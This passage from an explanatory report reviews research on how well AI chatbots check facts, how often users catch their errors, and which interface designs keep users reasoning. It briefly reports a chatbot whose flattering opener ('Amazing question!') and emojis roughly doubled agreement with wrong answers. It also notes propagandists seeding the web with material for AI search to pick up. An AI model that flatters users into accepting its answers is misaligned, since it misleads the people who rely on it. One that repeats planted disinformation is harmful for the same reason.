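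Even if the paradox is real, it would be a poor reason to build a worse assistant, because some users would believe its errors. Tasks that make people check seem a safer way to get the same benefit, but proving that they work would take a large experiment. For example, the theory predicts that doubts about the assistant make no difference once a task requires checking. Trattner estimates that researchers would need about 530 people in each group to show that any difference is smaller than two points. His whole trial had only slightly more people than that.

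The theory also assumes that a correct explanation from an independent source follows every claim. A teacher or training program can arrange that, but a parent who asks an assistant about cough syrup usually gets no such explanation.

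## Whether users notice when the assistant is wrong

A parent who gets no such explanation has to notice without help if the assistant is wrong about the recall. People who hope to learn from an assistant may also learn its mistakes if they don't notice them, and people who simply rely on one have to know which answers to doubt. Researchers use the term "overreliance" for accepting an assistant's output when it is wrong. The harm from overreliance depends partly on how often it happens.

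### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Audits from 2025 found that AI assistants often made mistakes with news. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported that all eight AI search engines tested by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism were bad at citing news. One of them, Grok 3, was wrong in 94% of its attempts to identify news articles, according to The Debrief. Josh Bersin's *BBC Finds That 45% of AI Queries Produce Erroneous Answers* (2025) refers to an audit by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, but the 45% includes answers with any significant problem, such as poor sourcing. NewsGuard (2025), which rates news sources, found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about controversial news topics 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier.

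These figures are a poor guide to current assistants because the companies have since released newer models. The audits also measured different things, so a chatbot that cannot identify which newspaper published an article may still answer correctly when asked whether a medicine is safe.

*Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI*, a 2026 study from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), tested six chatbots that could search the web. For two weeks in February 2026, researchers asked them a total of 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on that day's BBC News articles in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%. Across all six chatbots, including the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, about 88% of answers were correct.

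People who use a chatbot don't normally give it a list of possible answers. Without the options, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points, which would put even the best systems at around 80%. BBC articles are also easy to find online, and *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), the paper behind the audit, treats them as a best case. But the test penalised companies that respect the BBC's ban on copying its articles. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC, and GPT-5 almost never did, so they had to find the same facts elsewhere.

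Most errors came from the search, not from faulty reasoning. In 39% of the wrong answers, the chatbot had not found a relevant enough source, and in another 33% it had answered from a source about a related but different topic. One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi service had reported 7%, but the chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%. Anyone who opened that site would have thought it confirmed the answer. They would have needed a second source to notice a problem, and then some way to decide which figure was better.

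Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other five regions. The chatbots could read Hindi well enough, but their searches often returned English pages instead of Hindi reporting.

### Loaded questions and fresh rumours

People who have just read a rumour often build it into their question. The parent might ask why the regulator withdrew the whole brand of cough syrup, when in fact it had recalled only two batches. To test how assistants handle such questions, the Stanford researchers altered some of the American questions by making one detail false, such as who had said something. Four leading models had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions, but on the altered ones Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 scored 19%. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but gave the right final answer only 55% of the time. An assistant may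 therefore flag a falsehood and still answer as if it were true.

Chatbots did much better in another test with loaded questions. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes how NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot caught the falsehood, and across all the questions the chatbots challenged false stories more often than the search engines did. They may have done better than in the Stanford test because journalists had probably written a lot about the monastery, whereas nobody had published corrections of the details the Stanford researchers had just invented.

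A new rumour is more like the invented details, because no one has corrected it yet. In February, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) began asking ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutrally worded question about each such claim just before publishing its article on it. In five months it recorded 39 major errors, six of them after the article had come out. Most of the models identified an AI-generated picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. All of those answered correctly once the fact-check was online, but two Gemini models continued to identify a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II Moon mission as real.

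Full Fact does not give the total number of questions, so readers cannot calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. OpenAI objected that the charity had used a channel for software developers instead of the ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to posts rather than the pictures, either of which could have affected the results. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website debunked the same claims when the company tried them. But Google ran its test after Full Fact had contacted it, by which time published fact-checks were available. The newest model in the trial, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also made several of the errors.

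Chatbots can also make mistakes on older subjects when the rules change or vary from place to place. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of those questions. Many answers were reliable, but some presented outdated information as current or gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. The Open Data Institute tested 11 models on questions about British public services and also found that their accuracy varied a great deal. A chatbot can also mislead when all its facts are right. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes answers that subtly make conspiracy theories seem respectable through poor context and judgment.

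### What people do with a wrong fact-check

Users might cope with an assistant's errors if wrong answers made them suspicious. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether wrong answers have this effect. Eighty people each judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to check. One group saw only the claims. Three other groups also saw ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation that GPT-3.5 had written from those passages, or both. A fifth group tried a method for reducing overreliance. GPT-3.5 reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

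| What people saw | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | Not given |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

Across all the claims, people did equally well with explanations and with Wikipedia passages, and explanations took less than half the time. But when the explanation was wrong, people did worse than those who had no help. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed the errors. When people saw the passages along with a wrong explanation, their accuracy was 43% rather than 35%, but with only 16 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

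Those who did catch an error from the explanation alone most often noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. For instance, GPT-3.5 rejected a claim about where the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried, then listed facts that supported it. Newer models probably contradict themselves less, which is an improvement but also gives people fewer chances to catch errors this way. The answer about Indian sailors, for example, contains no contradiction.

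In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 40 political headlines to 2,159 Americans, some of whom also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines as false, but confirmed only three of the 20 true ones. It called four of the true headlines false and was unsure about the other 13.

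Among people who had to view ChatGPT's fact-checks, discernment between true and false headlines was 4.5 points lower than in a control group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Fact-checks by humans raised discernment by 18 points, mainly by increasing belief in true headlines. ChatGPT's fact-checks clearly did harm in some cases. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, belief in it fell by about 13 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief in it rose by nine points. Perhaps people took the uncertainty as a sign that the headline might be true, since ChatGPT had called most of the other false headlines false.

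Today's assistants would probably do better overall in the same experiment, because a chatbot that can search the web would confirm far more than three of 20 true headlines. But people would still be misled when the assistant was wrong, unless they have become better at spotting bad advice since 2023.

A more recent experiment suggests that they haven't. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people a chatbot that could search the web and was based on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. They had planned to use a public collection of questions that earlier models had failed to answer correctly, but found that newer models could answer most of them. So they wrote five of their six questions themselves. One question was which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, but many websites name Asian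 elephants, whose later test became more famous.

The chatbot gave each person right answers to three of the questions and wrong answers to the other three. People could look anywhere else, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether they checked. They followed their own habits instead, and 82 of them opened ordinary websites for every question while 63 never did. People with more trust in chatbots checked less.

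Looking at more ordinary websites didn't make people more accurate either. But Yazan and colleagues had used the most common mistake in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so anyone who searched was likely to find it again. This is a hard test of verification, but it is realistic because an assistant that searches the web will tend to repeat errors that are common there.

The chatbot's manner may have affected people too. For about half of them, it opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis, which roughly doubled their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. Only seven people mentioned its tone when asked how they had decided what to trust. Knowing more about chatbots helped people get the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, even though it didn't make them check more often.

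Most people who started the survey left when they learned that they had to install the extension, so those who stayed may have been unusually trusting or keen. They also saw wrong answers half the time, which should have made them warier than people are at home. In a 2025 survey of 4,189 British adults by the consumer group Which?, about half of AI users trusted its answers to a great or reasonable extent, as did two thirds of frequent users.

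### Whether people open the cited sources

Opening a cited source is the most obvious way to check an answer, but few people do it. In the Pew browsing data, people clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with an AI summary. People report doing it more often. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a 2026 survey in which one in four ChatGPT users said they clicked through to links.

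The experiment by Yazan and colleagues offers a more encouraging explanation for the low numbers. The chatbot always supplied links, but these made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages people opened. Most participants looked at other pages, which they found through their own searches. A fact-checker might approve of this, because an assistant has already relied on the sources it cites, and someone who wants a separate opinion has to look elsewhere.

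Still, users can tell whether the assistant has reported a cited page correctly only by reading that page. Xu and colleagues found that about 4% of claims in Google's AI summaries conflicted with the pages cited for them. At that rate, someone who checked one claim a day against its source would find a conflict about once every 25 days, and would have little reason to keep checking.

### Whether citations raise trust by themselves

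Citations can make people trust an answer more even if they never open the sources. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with a large American sample in which links and citations increased trust in AI search results, even when the citations were wrong or invented. Familiar sources also seem to increase trust. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports a survey in which trust in AI answers depended on which news organisations they cited.

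Citing sources may not prompt people to check an AI answer. *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, by Knor, Reiss and colleagues, reports a 2026 conjoint experiment with 1,417 Germans. Participants saw AI answers about the 2024 European elections, with features varied at random, and chose which ones they would want to verify. Neither cited sources nor a notice advising people to verify the answer made them significantly more likely to want to, and highly credible sources made them less likely. People were more likely to want to verify an answer they already doubted, but that doesn't help them catch a mistake that seems plausible. The experiment measured what people said they would do, and far fewer would probably have followed through.

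The historians in the Stanford study made much the same mistake with the American College of Pediatricians' reference list. A chatbot's citations may deserve somewhat more trust because they usually come from a search, whereas the College chose its own references.

But people who want to mislead the public can influence those searches. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) describes growing concern that propagandists are flooding the web with material for AI to find, and notes that Russian disinformation has already reached Western AI systems.

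### Offering a check and getting people to use it

A notice that people can ignore may be less effective than a check they carry out. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar compared the two in an experiment in which 477 people used an AI assistant that gave them misinformation. One version of the assistant offered no way to verify its answers, one showed a cue about verification, one required people to carry out a check, and one made the check optional. The researchers also varied how conversational the assistant was.

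People trusted the more conversational assistant more, apparently because it seemed less like a machine. Acting on the check made the misinformation seem less credible. According to Trattner, the versions in which people acted on the check also lowered trust in the assistant, but the experiment detected no difference in how much people felt in control. So a check can make misinformation seem less credible without making people feel that the judgment is their own.

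The assistant in this experiment was spreading misinformation, so any drop in trust counted as an improvement. If the check also made people doubt correct answers, it made them more suspicious but not more discerning, as some media literacy training does. Testing for this would require an assistant that was sometimes right. The experiment also measured trust only at the time, so it can't show whether people would keep checking after a series of correct answers.

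### Two error rates

Assistants will probably keep getting more accurate. That should help, but it may also make the remaining errors harder to catch, because people will have less reason to look for them. Suppose one assistant gives the wrong verdict on 20% of claims and another on 2%. If people responded to both as they did to GPT-3.5's explanations in the experiment by Si and colleagues, they would accept 65% of the wrong verdicts and reject 13% of the right ones.

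| Per 100 claims | Assistant wrong 20% of the time | Assistant wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | 20 | 2 |
| Wrong verdicts people accept | 13 | 1.3 |
| Right verdicts people reject | 10.4 | 12.7 |
| Claims people judge correctly | 76.6 | 86.0 |
| Verdicts to check, on average, to find one error | 5 | 50 |
| Time this takes, at two minutes each | 10 minutes | 100 minutes |

The better assistant leaves people with far fewer false beliefs, although its rarer errors may well be harder to catch. Even if people stopped noticing errors altogether, they would accept two wrong verdicts per 100 claims instead of 13. They would have to ask more than six times as many questions to accept as many errors as before.

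With the better assistant, people would make most of their mistakes by rejecting correct verdicts. Someone who accepted every verdict would be right about 98 claims instead of 86. This supports the view that relying on a good checker is enough. It also fits Yazan and colleagues' observation that people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot tended to reject its answer, which helped when the answer was wrong and hurt when it was right.

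The averages leave out how much each error matters. If a two-minute check always exposes a wrong verdict, checking an assistant that errs 20% of the time is worthwhile when believing a wrong verdict would cause more than ten minutes of trouble. For the assistant that errs 2% of the time, the threshold is 100 minutes. A wrong verdict on most celebrity rumours would cause less trouble than either threshold, but one on a rumour about poisoned medicine could cause far more than both. The parent should therefore look up the regulator's notice even if the assistant has been right for months.

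Errors also cluster, which makes them easier to find. Suppose 90 of the 100 claims are about well-documented subjects, where the assistant errs 1% of the time, and ten are about fresh or local news, where it errs 11% of the time. It would still be wrong about 2% of the claims, but more than half of its errors would be among those ten. Checking only these would take 20 minutes and find 1.1 errors on average, or one for every 18 minutes of work, compared with one for every 100 minutes when checking all the claims. A person could do this without sensing that a particular answer was wrong, as long as they knew which kinds of questions the assistant gets wrong more often.

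## Which forms of help keep users reasoning

People who know where an assistant tends to go wrong know which answers to check, but they still have to check them. Researchers have tried to design help that requires some of that effort, for example by making people give their own answer first or by turning explanations into questions. If these changes make a large difference, people depend on assistants mainly because of how assistants usually give help. A small difference would strengthen the critics' case against AI help of any kind.

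Some of these experiments measure whether people catch the AI's mistakes while using it, and others measure whether people do better once they no longer have it. Most use tasks other than verification, such as choosing meals or solving mazes.

### Making people stop before they accept an answer

A cognitive forcing function interrupts people as they make a decision so that they think instead of following a first impression. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis serve this purpose, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

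Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three such interruptions in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replaced it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but it missed the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals. Two ordinary versions showed the suggestion immediately. Of the three forcing versions, one made people choose for themselves first, one made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and one made them click a button to see it.

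When the AI was wrong, people using the ordinary versions followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient only 8% of the time. Forcing lowered the first figure to 48% and raised the second to 27%. But people working without AI found the right ingredient in 49% of the same meals, so forcing restored only about half of the lost accuracy.

Forcing also failed to raise accuracy across all the meals, which was 57% with forcing and 56% with the ordinary versions. Together, these results imply that people in the forcing versions did about five percentage points worse when the AI was right, though a gap that small may be due to chance. Forcing may therefore have made people less willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong.

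The three forcing designs worked about equally well. People found them more complex than the ordinary versions and liked them slightly less, though chance could explain the difference in liking. Across all the versions with AI, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues did not test anyone afterwards without the AI, so their experiment shows only that forcing made people somewhat more careful while using it.

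### Explaining without recommending

People sometimes pick up knowledge while getting help with something else, which psychologists call incidental learning. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, looked for it in three experiments about food. Participants decided which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, and each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are high in fat. Each fact was tested with three different pairs of meals, one before any help, one with help and one afterwards.

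The researchers scored learning as the share of the possible improvement that a person achieved:

gain = (score after − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

Someone whose score rose from 50% to 67% would have a gain of 0.17 ÷ 0.50, or 0.34. If the score fell, the researchers divided by the earlier score instead. For comparison, each person also answered some questions with no help and heard only whether they were right.

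In the first experiment, a simulated AI gave a recommendation with an explanation. People made better choices while they had this help, but their later gain was 0.21, almost the same as the 0.19 on facts they got no help with. In the second, people answered first, then saw the recommendation and explanation and could change their answers. Their later gain was 0.12, compared with 0.16 without help. In the third, the AI gave only the explanation, so people who read that avocados are high in fat still had to work out which meal to choose. They made better choices while they had the explanation, and their later gain was 0.34, compared with 0.14 without help.

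Gajos and Mamykina describe a similar pattern in an earlier navigation study, in which some people saw their position on a map and others also saw arrows showing where to turn. Both groups found their way equally well, but those without arrows learned more about their surroundings.

The failure of the second design is harder to explain. In all three experiments, people learned well when they answered a question, heard whether they were right and then read an explanation (gains of 0.32 to 0.35). People in the second design also answered before reading the AI's explanation, yet they showed no detectable learning. Perhaps they simply accepted or rejected the recommendation, or perhaps people pay more attention to an explanation when they know they have just made a mistake. Evidence-first assistants work much like the second design, and in Trattner's trial, too, people who judged first did no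 better later.

The comparison between explanations with and without a recommendation is less secure than it looks, because it comes from separate experiments. Most participants were unpaid volunteers in the first experiment but paid in the third. This difference is less of a concern because Gajos and Mamykina repeated the third experiment with unpaid volunteers and got the same result. The designs also differed in that on-screen arrows pointed to the explanation in the third and to the recommended answer in the other two.

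With this kind of help, the parent with the cough syrup might read that the recall notice lists two batch numbers, then compare them with the number on the bottle. The parent would learn something about this recall. It is less clear that this would help with the next rumour, because participants in the food experiments only had to apply the same fact to another meal a few minutes later. Learning that avocados contain fat is more like learning that a particular institute is a front group than learning how to find that out.

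### Answering the mistake people are likely to make

An ordinary AI explanation lists the reasons for the AI's choice, including reasons the user already knew. A contrastive explanation gives the reasons that choice is better than another one, preferably the one the user would have made. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) compared the two.

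In the experiment, 628 people read about fictional characters and chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for each. The researchers had collected other people's choices and trained a simple model on them to predict the most likely wrong answer. If the AI recommended pilates for a character who wanted strength and flexibility, the contrastive explanation might be that resistance training builds more muscle but does less for flexibility. People did five cases alone, then 14 with help, then five more alone.

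| Help during the 14 cases | Correct afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a randomly chosen exercise | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice, made first | 43% |
| Contrast with the likeliest wrong choice | 47% |

An explanation that drew a contrast with the most likely wrong choice clearly beat an ordinary explanation. But the difference was eight percentage points on a five-case test, or less than half a case per person. A contrast with a random exercise did nearly as well, and the evidence that a well-chosen contrast teaches more than a random one is weak.

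Asking people to choose first did not improve learning here either, even though the explanation could then address their actual choice. It also made people feel less capable and less free than those who saw the contrast immediately, perhaps because the AI was telling them why they were wrong. How competent people felt was unrelated to how much they had learned.

The contrastive explanations did not make people better at rejecting bad advice. People followed the AI's wrong suggestions 58% of the time with either contrastive or ordinary explanations. When the AI was wrong, the alternative it argued against was usually even worse, so the explanation gave people another reason to accept the mistake.

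An assistant that checks claims could use the same method, since many mistakes in verification are predictable. It might say that a ".org" address and a long list of references make the site look reliable, but anyone can have both. This addresses an error many of the Stanford students made and applies to other websites too. However, nobody in the exercise experiment had to judge a source, and all the tests took place in a single session.

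### Asking instead of telling

A question can lead people to an explanation without giving it to them. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), about 200 people judged whether statements were logically sound. Some got an ordinary AI explanation, and others got the explanation as a question. If someone argued that a syrup must be poisonous because a child fell ill after taking it, the explanation might be that one illness does not prove the cause. The question might be, "If a child fell ill after taking the syrup, does it follow that the syrup was to blame?"

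People who got questions from the AI were better at spotting flawed statements than those who got explanations or no feedback, and they were more eager to check further sources. But they judged the statements with the questions in front of them, so the result does not show that they would have thought of the questions themselves. A pointed question can also reveal the answer. If an assistant asks one only when something is wrong, users may learn to treat every question as a warning.

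Designers have adopted the idea anyway. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* recommends putting questions next to AI output, but warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and advises developers to test them on their own users. *Questions* (2025) sorts Socratic questions into types for a "reflection machine" that would question decision-makers instead of advising them, but gives no evidence that the questions work.

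The maths tutor that withheld solutions from Turkish pupils did not raise their exam scores, although longer dialogues ought to give people more practice. Rani and colleagues also found only a weak link between guiding questions and better judgment afterwards.

### A questioning chatbot in three countries

Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, tested a questioning chatbot on misinformation with about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore. They used real photographs with false captions. One showed a 2020 parade in Ohio supporting the president, with a caption claiming that more than 200,000 Amish voters had registered to vote for Trump in Pennsylvania in 2024. Because the photographs are real, the way to catch the deception is to find out where they came from.

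The chatbot led people through five steps, including comparing the picture with the caption, checking the source and weighing the surrounding evidence. It asked a question at each step and gave its verdict only at the end. Other groups received links, a written fact-check or unrelated news.

Immediately afterwards, the chatbot group's discernment was about 0.10 standard deviations better than the control group's, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The links and the written fact-check did not clearly improve discernment. All three kinds of help made people slightly less willing to share false items.

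A week later, when people judged items without help, the chatbot group's advantage had disappeared. Jaidka and colleagues argue that the chatbot may have done harm, because its users' scores fell by 0.10 points on a five-point scale relative to the control group's. But these users had started about 0.07 points ahead, so the fall would leave them only about 0.03 points behind, and chance could explain the fall. The researchers also note that scores fell less among people who got links or a written fact-check, but those people had hardly any advantage to lose.

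The signs of harm also varied by country. In India, scores fell even on claims the chatbot had never discussed. In Singapore, they fell on repeated claims but not on new ones, and in the United States there was no consistent effect. The differences between countries were not statistically reliable, so these patterns may be noise.

The trial is a poor test of patient tutoring because few people seem to have talked with the chatbot for long. The logs contain 12,912 messages in 3,823 conversations, an average of 3.4 each, which is too few for most people to have answered a question at all five steps. In Singapore, people typically spent less than a minute on the fact-checking page. When the chatbot summed up its findings, hardly anyone replied at length, and those who did mostly accepted the verdict. One American wrote, "I will accept this as fact." Some users complained that the chatbot was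 slow or repeated itself.

A conversation can also make people overconfident. Jaidka and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 894 people in the United States and India received political information from a chatbot or as a plain list. The chatbot's users were more confident and thought they had learned more, but they were worse at telling true claims from false ones. Jaidka and colleagues' own chatbot did not raise users' confidence, and in India confidence fell, perhaps because the chatbot showed people evidence against their beliefs.

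### Making the check cheap

The designs described so far make people think more. Another approach is to make mistakes easier to catch. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

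They tested this with mazes. An AI suggested which of four exits was correct, and it was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only its answer, while others also saw its route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could catch the error. On small and medium mazes, which people could solve fairly easily themselves, the drawn route made no clear difference. On the largest mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers.

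The same route written in words ("left, up, right") did not help, since people had to trace it themselves. In a follow-up experiment, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people tried that version. Paying people 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze also reduced overreliance, which suggests that a parent worried about medicine might check more carefully than someone reading celebrity gossip.

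A claim about a recall is easier to check if the assistant quotes the sentence that lists the affected batches than if it links to a 40-page document, just as a route drawn on a maze is easier to check than one written out in words. But a maze shows everything a person needs to check the answer, whereas a quoted source may itself be wrong. For example, a quote from the industry website would have supported the wrong figure for the share of Indian sailors.

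### Sources and contradictions

Links to sources should make checking easier too. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 American adults answered eight hard yes-or-no questions with help from an AI that was wrong half the time. The AI's answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither, and the researchers asked people not to do their own searches.

| What came with the answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
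|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. With links alone, people accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the links removed most of the protection against wrong answers.

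Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened one answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but ignored them. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. Even they got most of these questions wrong, although the linked pages were generally accurate.

Explanations and links also made participants less likely to want to ask the AI a follow-up question. After a correct answer, 71% wanted to ask one if nothing was added, 28% if the answer came with an explanation, and 13% if it came with an explanation and links. Having no further questions is reasonable if the answer has settled the matter, but even after wrong answers with both, only 26% wanted to ask more.

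Three of the 12 wrong explanations happened to contradict themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent. Contradictions helped, but most people missed or ignored them, even though each explanation was only a paragraph long.

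### Comparing the designs

| Design | Effect with the tool | Effect without it | Cost in time or liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) | Wrong suggestions followed 48% of the time, not 64% | Not tested | Seemed more complex; one version added a 30-second wait |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation (Gajos and Mamykina) | Better choices | No detectable learning, same session | Not measured |
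| Explanation without recommendation (Gajos and Mamykina) | Better choices | Gain of 0.34, against 0.14 without help, same session | Not measured |
| Contrast with the likeliest mistake (Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) | As accurate as with an ordinary explanation | 47% correct, against 39%, same session | None found, unless people had to choose first |
| Explanation as a question (Danry and colleagues) | Flawed statements easier to spot | No result reported | No result reported |
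| Questioning chatbot (Jaidka and colleagues) | Discernment up 0.10 standard deviations | No advantage after one week | Some complaints about slow or repetitive replies |
| Route drawn on a maze (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Fewer wrong answers followed on the hardest mazes | Not tested | Less effort to check |
| Links without an explanation (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*) | Wrong answers followed 68% of the time, not 78% | Not tested | 11 to 30 seconds more per question |

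The food and exercise experiments are good evidence that the form of help matters, since people learned more from some kinds of AI explanation than from others. But those gains appeared within minutes, on tasks where people could reuse the same facts or rules. The three trials that tested verification after a week or more, including those of Althea's guided mode and Trattner's evidence-first assistant, found no lasting advantage for the design that required more of the user. Trattner likewise argues that the food and exercise experiments cannot substitute for a delayed test of verification.

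The delay may explain the difference, or checking a source may be harder to learn than a fact about avocados. It may also matter that the assistants in all three verification trials eventually gave a verdict, since people in the food experiments learned from the AI only when it made no recommendation. An assistant that supplied evidence but never gave a verdict might therefore teach more than these did, but this would need to be tested on new claims after a delay.

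Designs that demand thought tend to give more help to people who already enjoy thinking. In the meal experiment, when the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct replacements from 2% to 11% among people who like mental effort. The rise among the others, from 3% to 6%, could be chance. Explanations without recommendations also taught people who like mental effort more, with a gain of 0.39 compared with 0.26 for the others. Contrastive explanations worked better for people who are willing to consider other views. These designs may therefore be least useful to the people who most need practice.

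In most of these experiments, participants were paid and could not switch to a different version if they disliked theirs. A parent who has to wait 30 seconds or answer five questions before learning whether a medicine is safe can open another assistant that answers immediately. None of the experiments measured how many people would choose the more demanding design, or keep using it, if an easier one were available.

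## How an assistant should present evidence

Companies that build assistants have to decide how to present evidence before better experiments are available, because every reply already puts the evidence in some order. Suppose a user pastes the minimumwage.com article, which argued that Danish-level wages would raise food prices and reduce jobs, and asks whether to trust it. The three invented replies below use what the Stanford study reported about the site in 2017. A real assistant would have to check whether the same people still run the site.

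### Three replies to one question

The fastest reply is a verdict with links:

> I wouldn't treat this as independent research. The site is a project of the Employment Policies Institute, which was created by Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, which employ many low-wage workers. The article's figures could still be right. (Links: SourceWatch, National Public Radio)

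An assistant could instead set out the evidence and ask for the user's view:

> According to its "About" page, the site is a project of the Employment Policies Institute, a nonprofit that sponsors "nonpartisan research". SourceWatch, a wiki about lobbying, lists the institute among several groups that a public relations firm set up. It also quotes a New York Times reporter who visited the institute and saw no sign of an office. How far would you trust the article, and why? I'll give my verdict after you answer.

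Or it could give only a first step:

An assistant can encourage people to find out who runs a site before they judge an article on it. It can suggest opening the "About" page, copying the organisation's name and searching for it in a new tab, then looking down the whole page of results before choosing one that the organisation didn't write. The assistant should then ask what they learned from that result. It should also tell them that they can ask for the answer at any point.

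| Reply | What the user gets now | What the user can practise | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict with links | The sponsor and its interest in the subject | Opening a link, for those who bother | Seconds, but an error would be easy to miss |
| Evidence, then the user's view | Most of the same facts, with the verdict a message later | Weighing evidence that the assistant found | Perhaps a minute |
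| Guided first step | No answer yet | Leaving the page, searching, choosing a result | Several minutes, and a risk of stopping too early |

The guided reply prompts the user to ask who ran the site, which most of the Stanford students didn't think to do. But most of them never found the public relations firm, even with a hint. A user who stopped after the first step might believe that a nonpartisan institute ran the site, and would then be worse informed than someone who had read the verdict. The reply works only if the assistant then suggests finding out who is behind the institute.

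The reply that gives evidence instead of a verdict leaves the user less to practise than it seems to, because the assistant has already done the searching and nearly everything it found supports the same conclusion. SourceWatch called the institute a front group, and repeating that phrase in the reply would have given the verdict away.

None of the replies settles whether higher wages would eliminate jobs. Industry funding is a reason to look for other economists' work, but it doesn't refute the argument. Only the verdict reply mentions this, and the other two could leave a user thinking that looking up the sponsor had answered the economic question.

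### What supports each choice

Sensible design principles are not enough to show that a way of presenting evidence will teach people to judge claims themselves. Churina and colleagues built Althea's guided mode on four such principles: users chose their own route through the evidence, gave a provisional judgment after each step, saw excerpts and details of the sources, and explained their verdict at the end. People who tried it in interviews liked it, and one said, "I know why I believe this now, not just what the answer is." But ten days after using it, people in the main experiment judged new claims no better than those who had read unrelated news.

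| Choice | Suggestion | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Order of verdict and evidence | Verdict first, unless the user wants practice | Experiment: no lasting advantage found for holding it back |
| Who is behind a source | Name them and show where the information came from | Analogy with courses in lateral reading |
| Disagreement and uncertainty | Explain what is disputed or missing | Experiment shows that bare uncertainty can mislead; the remedy is untested |
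| Repeated sources | Group links by their origin | Untested |
| Search path | Show it in a line or two | Analogy with mazes for catching errors; untested for learning |
| Fading help | Offer it to people who want to learn | Untested |

### Where to put the verdict

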